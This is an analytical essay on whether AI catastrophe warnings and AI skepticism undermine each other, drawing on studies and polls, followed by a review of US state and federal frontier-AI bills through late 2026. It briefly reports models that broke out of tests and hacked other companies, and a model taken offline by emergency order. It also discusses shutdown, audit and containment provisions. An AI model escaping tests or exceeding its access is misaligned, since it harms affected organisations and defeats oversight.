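Product claims can inflate people's opinion of a model. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people worked with one of six language models after reading a page that described it accurately or as a better or worse model. Some people using GPT-3.5, for instance, thought they had GPT-5. Before they started, people with an oversold model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for people with an undersold one. Using the models narrowed this gap but didn't close it.

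How the model was described didn't affect the quality of the finished work, but it did affect how people worked. When inventing funny acronyms, people with an oversold model handed in text about twice as close to the model's own wording, even though they were usually assigned weaker models. That looks like overtrust, though the stakes were low. The experiment supports half of Salvaggio's argument, that a model's reputation for ability can persist after people use it, but it doesn't show that warnings create that reputation.

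Hou, Hao and colleagues came closer to testing warnings in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). They analyzed responses from 815 Americans who answered questions about AI before and after reading a set of articles. Most of the articles were neutral, and the researchers had edited them so that some described AI in human terms, such as how models "think", and others avoided such terms. The human terms had little or no immediate effect on people's views, which counts against the part of Salvaggio's argument about vocabulary.

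Another 97 participants read articles about catastrophic risks, including one that compared AI's possible power to that of nuclear weapons. These articles substantially changed their views and led them to describe AI in more human terms. The questions included losing control of AI, whether AI would match human doctors in 10 to 20 years, and who is responsible when AI does harm, but they didn't measure whether people trusted an answer from a present-day chatbot.

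No published experiment seems to have tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe change how much people trust or use today's AI, so the first charge is still a plausible guess. Researchers could test it without much difficulty by giving some people articles about AI catastrophe and others articles about an unrelated subject, having everyone do a task with an AI that is sometimes wrong, and counting how many wrong answers each group accepts.

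Warnings about ordinary faults have a clearer effect. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), people used a browser extension that warned them about everyday chatbot risks. They came to see the chatbot's answers as less consistently correct, although their overall trust in chatbots hardly changed. People who warn about future AI could therefore reduce the risk that worries Salvaggio by also describing the faults of today's systems. When a government agency announces that a model can break into a company network, it could add that the result doesn't show whether the model can safely handle the company's refunds.

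### Do people forget about present harms?

The second charge became common in 2023, after prominent researchers and executives warned that AI might cause human extinction. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay defending discussion of extinction, quotes a June 2023 Nature editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk draw individual readers' attention away from present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They randomly assigned people to see five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its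 benefits. A control group saw no headlines. To make the headlines sound alike, the researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times.

The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The distraction charge predicts that concern about immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, would fall at the same time. Compared with the control group, it changed as follows:

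| View of immediate harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| How likely they are (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| How large their impact would be (1 to 10) | −0.42, just short of significant | +0.11, not significant |

These significance levels are adjusted for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested. The drop of 0.42 is the only sign of distraction, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. That experiment's figures imply a 95 percent range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the effect on perceived impact, so a large drop is unlikely. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

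The experiments measured opinions right after people read a few headlines. Years of alarming news might have a different effect, and public opinion has changed a lot since mid-2024. The second experiment also measured the "perceived power of AI", which is close to what Salvaggio has in mind, but the result isn't in the main article.

Some people worried about catastrophe draw a stronger conclusion from the study. The title of one online commentary, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, implies that each worry tends to strengthen the other. The 0.18 rise in the first experiment is consistent with that, but the later results are too weak to establish it.

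Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, partly from a message test with 1,063 people, that the public becomes more concerned about AI when it hears about effects on jobs, relationships and mental health than when it hears about extinction. Campaigners who worry about AI catastrophe and want support for safety laws may therefore do better by talking about problems that people can already see.

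### Money and legislation

Warnings about powerful AI could distract a foundation or a legislature even if they don't distract ordinary readers. A foundation has a fixed budget, and a committee that spends a month on bioweapons can't spend that month on hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, therefore concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's findings don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

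The extinction warnings of 2023 don't seem to have distracted funders from AI's current harms that year. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the warnings, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. Groups doing this work might have received even more without the warnings, and a few grants can't show whether funders were distracted in later years.

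The evidence from legislation is more mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous models. A few days later, Britain held an international summit on AI safety, where three of the four discussions about risks dealt mainly with catastrophic ones. The Illinois audit law covers only catastrophic risk, and the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses while keeping the duties it places on developers of the most advanced models. A skeptic could fairly say that in Illinois and the EU, people worried about catastrophe got their rules first.

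That still doesn't show that one set of rules displaced the other. The European Commission said it delayed mainly because the technical standards weren't ready, and companies had complained about the burden. Rules for a few large developers are also easier to pass than rules for every hospital and employer, because fewer organizations have a reason to oppose them. Proving distraction would require finding a bill on present harms that failed because legislators had turned their attention to catastrophic risks instead.

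A similar problem affects the claim that talk of extinction drives investment in AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation: ChatGPT's success attracted investors, and the resulting rush to build AI made more people worry about extinction. If so, investment and fear rose together because ChatGPT's success led to both.

### What Americans worry about

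Many Americans worry about both catastrophe and everyday harm from AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 73 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Since these figures total 126 percent, at least 26 percent of respondents must hold both views, and the real share is probably higher.

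A poll that month by AP-NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, allows a similar calculation. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to protecting workers, and about eight in ten wanted the same for keeping AI under human control. At least six in ten must therefore have wanted both.

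The percentages depend on the wording. People can easily agree that they are "somewhat concerned" that AI could "potentially" threaten survival. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, therefore compared five surveys that recruited people at random and asked about AI in different ways. Many people chose a neutral answer when the survey offered one, but negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 percent were more excited than concerned, up from a ratio of about two to one in 2021.

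These polls are some evidence against the idea that warnings have left the public too trusting. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* describes an earlier Quinnipiac poll, from March, in which only 3 percent would let AI alone evaluate a medical scan, even if it had proved more accurate than people, and 81 percent wanted AI and a doctor together. But people don't always behave as their answers suggest, and someone who tells a pollster that AI is untrustworthy may still accept its answer when tired. The clinicians in the knee MRI experiment didn't think the AI had misled them, although it sometimes had.

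The polls are also weak evidence of whether people think AI is brittle. Someone who fears losing a job to AI may fear that it works too well. People who want a doctor to check a more accurate machine aren't raising a skeptic's objection either, if the skeptic cares only about errors.

### Does dismissing AI leave society unprepared?

People concerned about AI catastrophe charge in turn that skeptics falsely reassure the public that powerful AI is far away. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened and found that most people had expected too little progress. The public and superforecasters underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, also scored his own forecasts.

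| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
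| AI solves an important open problem in mathematics | AI researchers in 2024: about 2054 | Hundreds solved by October 2026 |

Marcus called a 2025 prediction of such progress in mathematics "pure fantasy". Forecasters did better on the economy, where most correctly expected no large effects on growth or employment by now. The record therefore counts heavily against the ceiling claim, but it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that capabilities can improve quickly while their effects arrive slowly. It doesn't show whether models are brittle, because a model can solve a famous mathematical problem and still make mistakes on routine tasks such as processing a refund.

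Other forecasters were more accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. The clear exception among the benchmarks was a cybersecurity test, on which AI scored 82 percent and the median forecast was 62 percent. That underestimate matters because organizations need time to prepare for better hackers.

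Suppose a utility needs 24 months to secure its old equipment, and experts expect a dangerous hacking ability to arrive in five years. The utility plans to start in three years and finish just in time. If the ability arrives after only two years, the utility will be exposed for 24 months even if it starts work that day. If the utility instead starts right away and the forecast proves right, it will have spent the money three years earlier than necessary. For a utility, spending too early is usually much less harmful than being exposed.

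For a hospital choosing a diagnostic tool, expecting too little is less harmful than expecting too much, because the hospital can keep using doctors until it has evidence that the tool works. People can therefore plan for fast progress when defending against AI, while still demanding proof that it works before relying on it. This is perhaps the best answer to both charges, since it lets people both warn about strong AI and criticize weak AI.

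Todd's scoring shows that people underestimated AI, but not that skeptics caused them to. The public may have extrapolated from older technology without ever reading a skeptic. People who worry about AI catastrophe have no better evidence that skeptics' claims left society unprepared than Salvaggio has that warnings made people trust chatbots.

### Rules against false claims about AI

Legislators can't sensibly ban gloomy or dismissive opinions about AI, but they can punish companies for false statements about their products. *Beyond the AI Hype*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes "AI washing", or exaggerating a product's use of AI, as widespread. An experiment by Morabito and colleagues suggests that using a product won't fully correct a customer's false impression of it, which is a good reason to stop the false claim itself.

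American regulators already do this under ordinary consumer law, which requires companies to have evidence for factual claims before they advertise them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000, and the order became final in February 2025. That August, the FTC finalized an order against Workado, which had claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98 percent accurate. In a test on general writing, the tool was 53 percent accurate.

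In September 2024, the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarizes patients' records. The company had advertised a rate of severe errors below 1 in 100,000. By the same arithmetic as for the help-desk agent, an auditor would need to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error to be 95 percent confident in that claim. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed that for five years it would explain how it calculates such figures and disclose known risks. For a skeptic, this remedy is close to ideal because it gives hospitals better information without banning the product.

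These cases are less useful to someone worried about catastrophe, because advertising law mostly targets companies that exaggerate, and a developer with a dangerous model may be tempted to understate what it can do.

| False claim | Who is most harmed | Law that might apply |
|---|---|---|
| The product works better than it does | People who rely on it | Ordinary advertising law |
| Its safeguards are stronger than they are | Customers and potential victims of misuse or escape | Advertising law and some state AI safety laws |
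| The model is less dangerous than it is | Defenders who don't prepare | Some state AI safety laws |
| The model is more dangerous than it is | People who overtrust it, and investors | Mostly laws protecting investors |

California's law on frontier models, which took effect in January 2026, covers the second and third kinds of claim. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk, and the state can seek up to $1 million per violation. The California attorney general's suit against OpenAI also alleges that the company exaggerated how well it could contain its models. Both worries support rules against false claims about safeguards, because a hospital and a national security agency both need to know whether a safeguard works.

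The FTC has been less willing to hold companies responsible for what customers might do with a tool. In 2024 it issued an order against Rytr, whose writing assistant could produce detailed fake reviews. It set the order aside in December 2025, citing the Trump administration's policy on AI. The case was about misuse rather than exaggerated abilities, so people worried about misuse can't count on consumer law to replace rules on safeguards.

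The fourth kind of claim is the hardest to regulate. A skeptic might want to fine an executive for saying that the company's next model could outsmart humanity, as advertising disguised as a warning. But the statement is a prediction, and by Todd's scoring, company leaders' predictions were more accurate than the public's. A company that feared a fine might also keep quiet about a real danger. Legislators could instead require evidence for statements about what a model can do now, and protect good-faith predictions and warnings. California's law already exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

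## Have the two camps backed the same laws?

Skeptics and people worried about catastrophe have cooperated more often to stop a law than to pass one. Skeptics disagreed with each other about California's SB 1047 in 2024. The milder state laws that followed met less resistance, but few well-known skeptics campaigned for them. The two camps have been most united against federal attempts to override state AI laws, because both had state laws they wanted to keep.

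### SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut down every copy they controlled, hire an outside auditor each year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack that did $500 million in damage. Each developer would have judged that risk for itself instead of applying for a license, but the state could have sued a developer that judged badly.

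Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most prominent scientists worried about loss of control, supported the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun are both skeptical of language models, but they took opposite sides on the bill. Marcus urged Newsom to sign it while warning that it wouldn't be nearly enough. He doesn't trust AI companies to behave responsibly, which is a reason to regulate them however weak their products are. LeCun said the bill rested on an "illusion" of existential risk promoted by a few "delusional think-tanks". His objection resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people because of beliefs that others can reasonably reject. But LeCun also worked for Meta,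 which gave away its model weights, and the bill would have held it responsible for what other people did with them. It's therefore unclear how much his doubts about existential risk alone explain his opposition.

Other critics cared more about the bill's effects than about its premise. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that it would discourage companies from sharing models that universities and small firms depend on. Andrew Ng, another computer scientist, wanted the state to regulate applications of AI and leave the underlying technology alone.

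Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he complained that it ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments" and said that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". A skeptic might make both points. He also wrote that smaller models might prove just as dangerous, which is more a reason for a broader law than for no law. In the month before the veto, he had signed 17 narrower bills on generative AI, so he was willing to regulate how people used AI but not yet what developers could release.

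### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked Li and other academics for advice on regulating frontier models. Rishi Bommasani, who often writes with Narayanan and Kapoor, led the writing of the group's report, which came out in June 2025. Contributors included Deborah Raji, who has argued that regulators should first ask whether AI products work at all. The group recommended disclosure, incident reporting, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers. It took no position on any bill, but Wiener used its recommendations in his next one, SB 53. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) describes SB 53 as Wiener's return after the defeat of SB 1047.

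SB 53 requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, describe each new model when they release it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. It does not ban risky releases, require audits or impose a shutdown duty. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that state bills had moved from liability toward transparency partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, several technology trade groups opposed it, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

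New York's RAISE Act became milder in a similar way, but much later in the process. Legislators passed a version in June 2025 that Hinton and Bengio supported. Even Jack Clark of Anthropic worried that it could burden small companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

| | The bill legislators passed | The law after the agreed changes |
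|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Risky releases | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Not forbidden |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| New regulator | None | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

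The law takes effect in January 2027. Developers must still report safety incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than in California.

According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, there are signs of consensus on regulating frontier AI through published safety plans. But the consensus formed mostly among legislators, AI companies and people worried about catastrophe. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the two state laws, like Illinois's audit law, define catastrophic risk by the harm from a single incident. That definition leaves out most product failures, so skeptics had little reason to campaign for the two laws and no strong reason to fight them. The California group's report is better evidence of common ground, because people with quite different views of AI worked out its recommendations together.

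### The fight over state laws

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. A Senate committee then rewrote the provision so that states would have to comply to get money from a federal broadband program, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. The ban would have covered rules on hiring software and medical tools as well as bills on catastrophic risk, so both camps had reason to oppose it.

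Amodei called a ten-year ban "far too blunt" in The New York Times. Amba Kak testified against it in the House. She helps run the AI Now Institute, a research group that criticizes the industry's power and its claims about its products. Forty state attorneys general also objected, as did some conservative Republicans who wanted to keep state laws on children's safety. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. A majority that large must have included many senators who held neither worry, some of whom just thought states should make their own laws.

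Republican leaders next tried to add an override to that year's defense bill. They failed, and the AI provisions that passed dealt with how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, as Tech Policy Press reported. President Trump then signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court but couldn't cancel them by itself.

An attempt in June 2026 was more serious because it paired the override with new federal rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of four leading AI companies twice a year. Unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats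 rejected the draft within hours.

People worried about catastrophe stood to gain the most from those audits, yet many of them opposed the draft too. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group concerned with loss of control, praised the draft's attention to that risk. But he also defended state laws on everyday harms, saying that existing state laws "do far more for Americans on issues like child safety and consumer protections", according to ArcaMax. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft was the best federal plan so far for frontier AI safety, but Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) called it "net-negative as written" because of the override.

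Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the draft and introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), the new version stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, but left them free to regulate how people use AI and to protect children. The revision mostly spared the state laws that skeptics care about and targeted the ones that people worried about catastrophe had won in California, New York and Illinois.

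That could have broken up the coalition, but consumer groups kept supporting state laws on frontier AI. In September, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Cause signed a letter to the Senate with the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Daniel Kokotajlo, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that would let states go further. The consumer groups may also have been protecting themselves, since a Congress that overrides one kind of state law could later override another.

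The letter is the clearest case of broad support for strong rules, and its signatories accepted a rationale that many skeptics reject, that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". But consumer groups are an imperfect stand-in for skeptics, because they oppose harmful products whether or not the products work and have no shared view on how capable AI will become. None of the best-known skeptics, such as Marcus, Narayanan, Kapoor or Bender, signed the letter.

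The coalition has been winning. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported in late November that technology companies had lost fights in the Senate and in Connecticut over whether to override state laws. By then, Congress was considering a minimum standard that states could exceed.

### The three federal proposals of late 2026

By early December, Congress had three major proposals on frontier AI: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a planned bill that Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined in November. None is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

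The bills differ mainly in how much the government could require of developers before any harm occurs. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

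The table sorts the main provisions by the worry each addresses. Details of the FRONTIER Act come from the July version, except in the last row, which uses the later revision. The July version would have barred states from adding some duties of their own.

| Provision | Proposal | Worry it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Public plans for managing severe risks | FRONTIER, SAFE AI | Catastrophe |
| A public report on each new model's abilities, intended uses and restrictions | FRONTIER | Both |
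| Incident reports | FRONTIER, SAFE AI | Catastrophe in FRONTIER; possibly both in SAFE AI, depending on which incidents count |
| Outside audits of the largest developers | FRONTIER | Catastrophe |
| Power to block a dangerous model | All three | Catastrophe |
| Approval before release | MONITOR | Catastrophe |
| Government evaluators inside companies | SAFE AI | Mostly catastrophe |
| Limits on the pace of development | SAFE AI | Catastrophe |
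| Liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | SAFE AI | Both |
| Room for stronger state laws | All three | Both |

Nothing in the table requires anyone to check whether an AI product works in the hospital or office that uses it. That is understandable in bills about frontier models, but a skeptic would therefore benefit mostly from side effects, such as better information for buyers. Leaving room for state laws may help a skeptic more than any of the federal duties, because states have been more willing to regulate particular uses.

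The June draft might have addressed skeptics' concerns slightly better. FPF points out that that draft did not limit catastrophic risk to a single incident, which might have allowed many small failures to be counted together. The July version restored the limit.

One clause in the July version could address both worries, perhaps by accident. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed organization to judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A developer can justify more risk under this standard by exaggerating how useful its model is. An assessor would therefore need good evidence that the model works, which is what skeptics have been asking for. But the bill didn't say how to measure the benefits, and a developer would probably offer its own estimate.

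Kapoor and Narayanan object to extraordinary interventions, so they might welcome the limits that the July version also put on emergency orders. A temporary order to suspend a model would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless officials made a new finding of danger. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. These orders would be the only way for officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The order that took Fable offline in June had no comparable protections.

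### Who has endorsed them

*What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, collects praise for the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Bullock, who had just called its predecessor net-negative, described this version as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Encode AI, which had co-sponsored SB 1047, considered the bill a step in the right direction. So did AVERI, the auditing institute Miles Brundage founded, although it wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation liked that the bill focused on a few companies and would "leave the rest of the ecosystem alone".

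ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the remaining override and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. Trahan's later revision addressed the objection to the override.

Most of these people work on AI safety or governance, and none is a leading skeptic. Trahan's office called them a broad coalition, which is fair if it refers to their politics but less accurate if it refers to their views about AI. A sponsor's office also chose which of their comments to publish, so the comments can't show how many people had doubts.

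There is even less of a record of who has endorsed the other two proposals. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes only the SAFE AI Act's three sponsors. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, so there has been almost no time for endorsements.

The sponsors give different reasons for acting. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote of an "existential threat to humankind" and called rogue AI agents "science fiction come to life". Jacobs pointed to models that had already broken out of tests and hacked other companies. Maloy, the only Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, said developers should be able to show "they've done their homework" before people use their systems widely. A skeptic could accept Maloy's reason without believing that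 AI threatens humanity.

### What predicts joint support?

SB 53 had a milder reception than SB 1047, which suggests that skeptics object less to transparency than to limits on release. But the bills differed in several ways, any of which could explain why SB 53 met less opposition. It dropped the ban on risky releases and the audit and shutdown duties, exposed open-weight developers to much less liability, and followed a year of work by a group that included one of SB 1047's main critics. Consumer groups also signed the September letter even though it called disclosure insufficient, which is evidence against a simple preference for transparency. But they signed after a summer of alarming incidents and might not have done so a year earlier.

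A justification based on catastrophe clearly put off LeCun. It didn't stop Marcus, who has played down the risk of extinction, from supporting SB 1047, and it didn't stop the consumer groups in September. So people who reject a bill's rationale don't always oppose the bill. The rationale may matter more to them when the bill would also hurt their interests.

That could be why open-weight models were so prominent in the dispute over SB 1047, where Li and LeCun both raised them. No later bill that came close to passing has tested this explanation, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require documents from open-weight developers. That skeptics decide whether to support a bill based on its effects on open models is therefore a reasonable conjecture from one case.

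The two camps have agreed most reliably when opposing the same measure. Groups from both sides opposed overriding state AI laws in 2025 and again in 2026, and Bullock's change of mind shows how much the override clause could matter to one careful reader. The two versions he judged came from the same sponsors seven weeks apart, although the second also had better rules on audits and reporting. But the override attempts were part of one long fight between much the same people, so they don't count as independent evidence. Joint opposition is also easier to organize, because groups that want different laws can all reject a ban on having any.

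There have been only about half a dozen major bills, which is too few to tell these four explanations apart. If each is either true or false, they can combine in 16 ways. Most of the skeptics' positions are also unknown, because many academics never endorse legislation.

The federal proposals may provide a better test. The FRONTIER and MONITOR acts would both create a federal regulator and leave stronger state laws in place, but only the MONITOR Act requires approval before release. If skeptics supported the FRONTIER Act and opposed the MONITOR Act, that would be decent evidence that they object to prior approval itself. The evidence would be stronger if Schiff defended his bill with Maloy's reason instead of his own.
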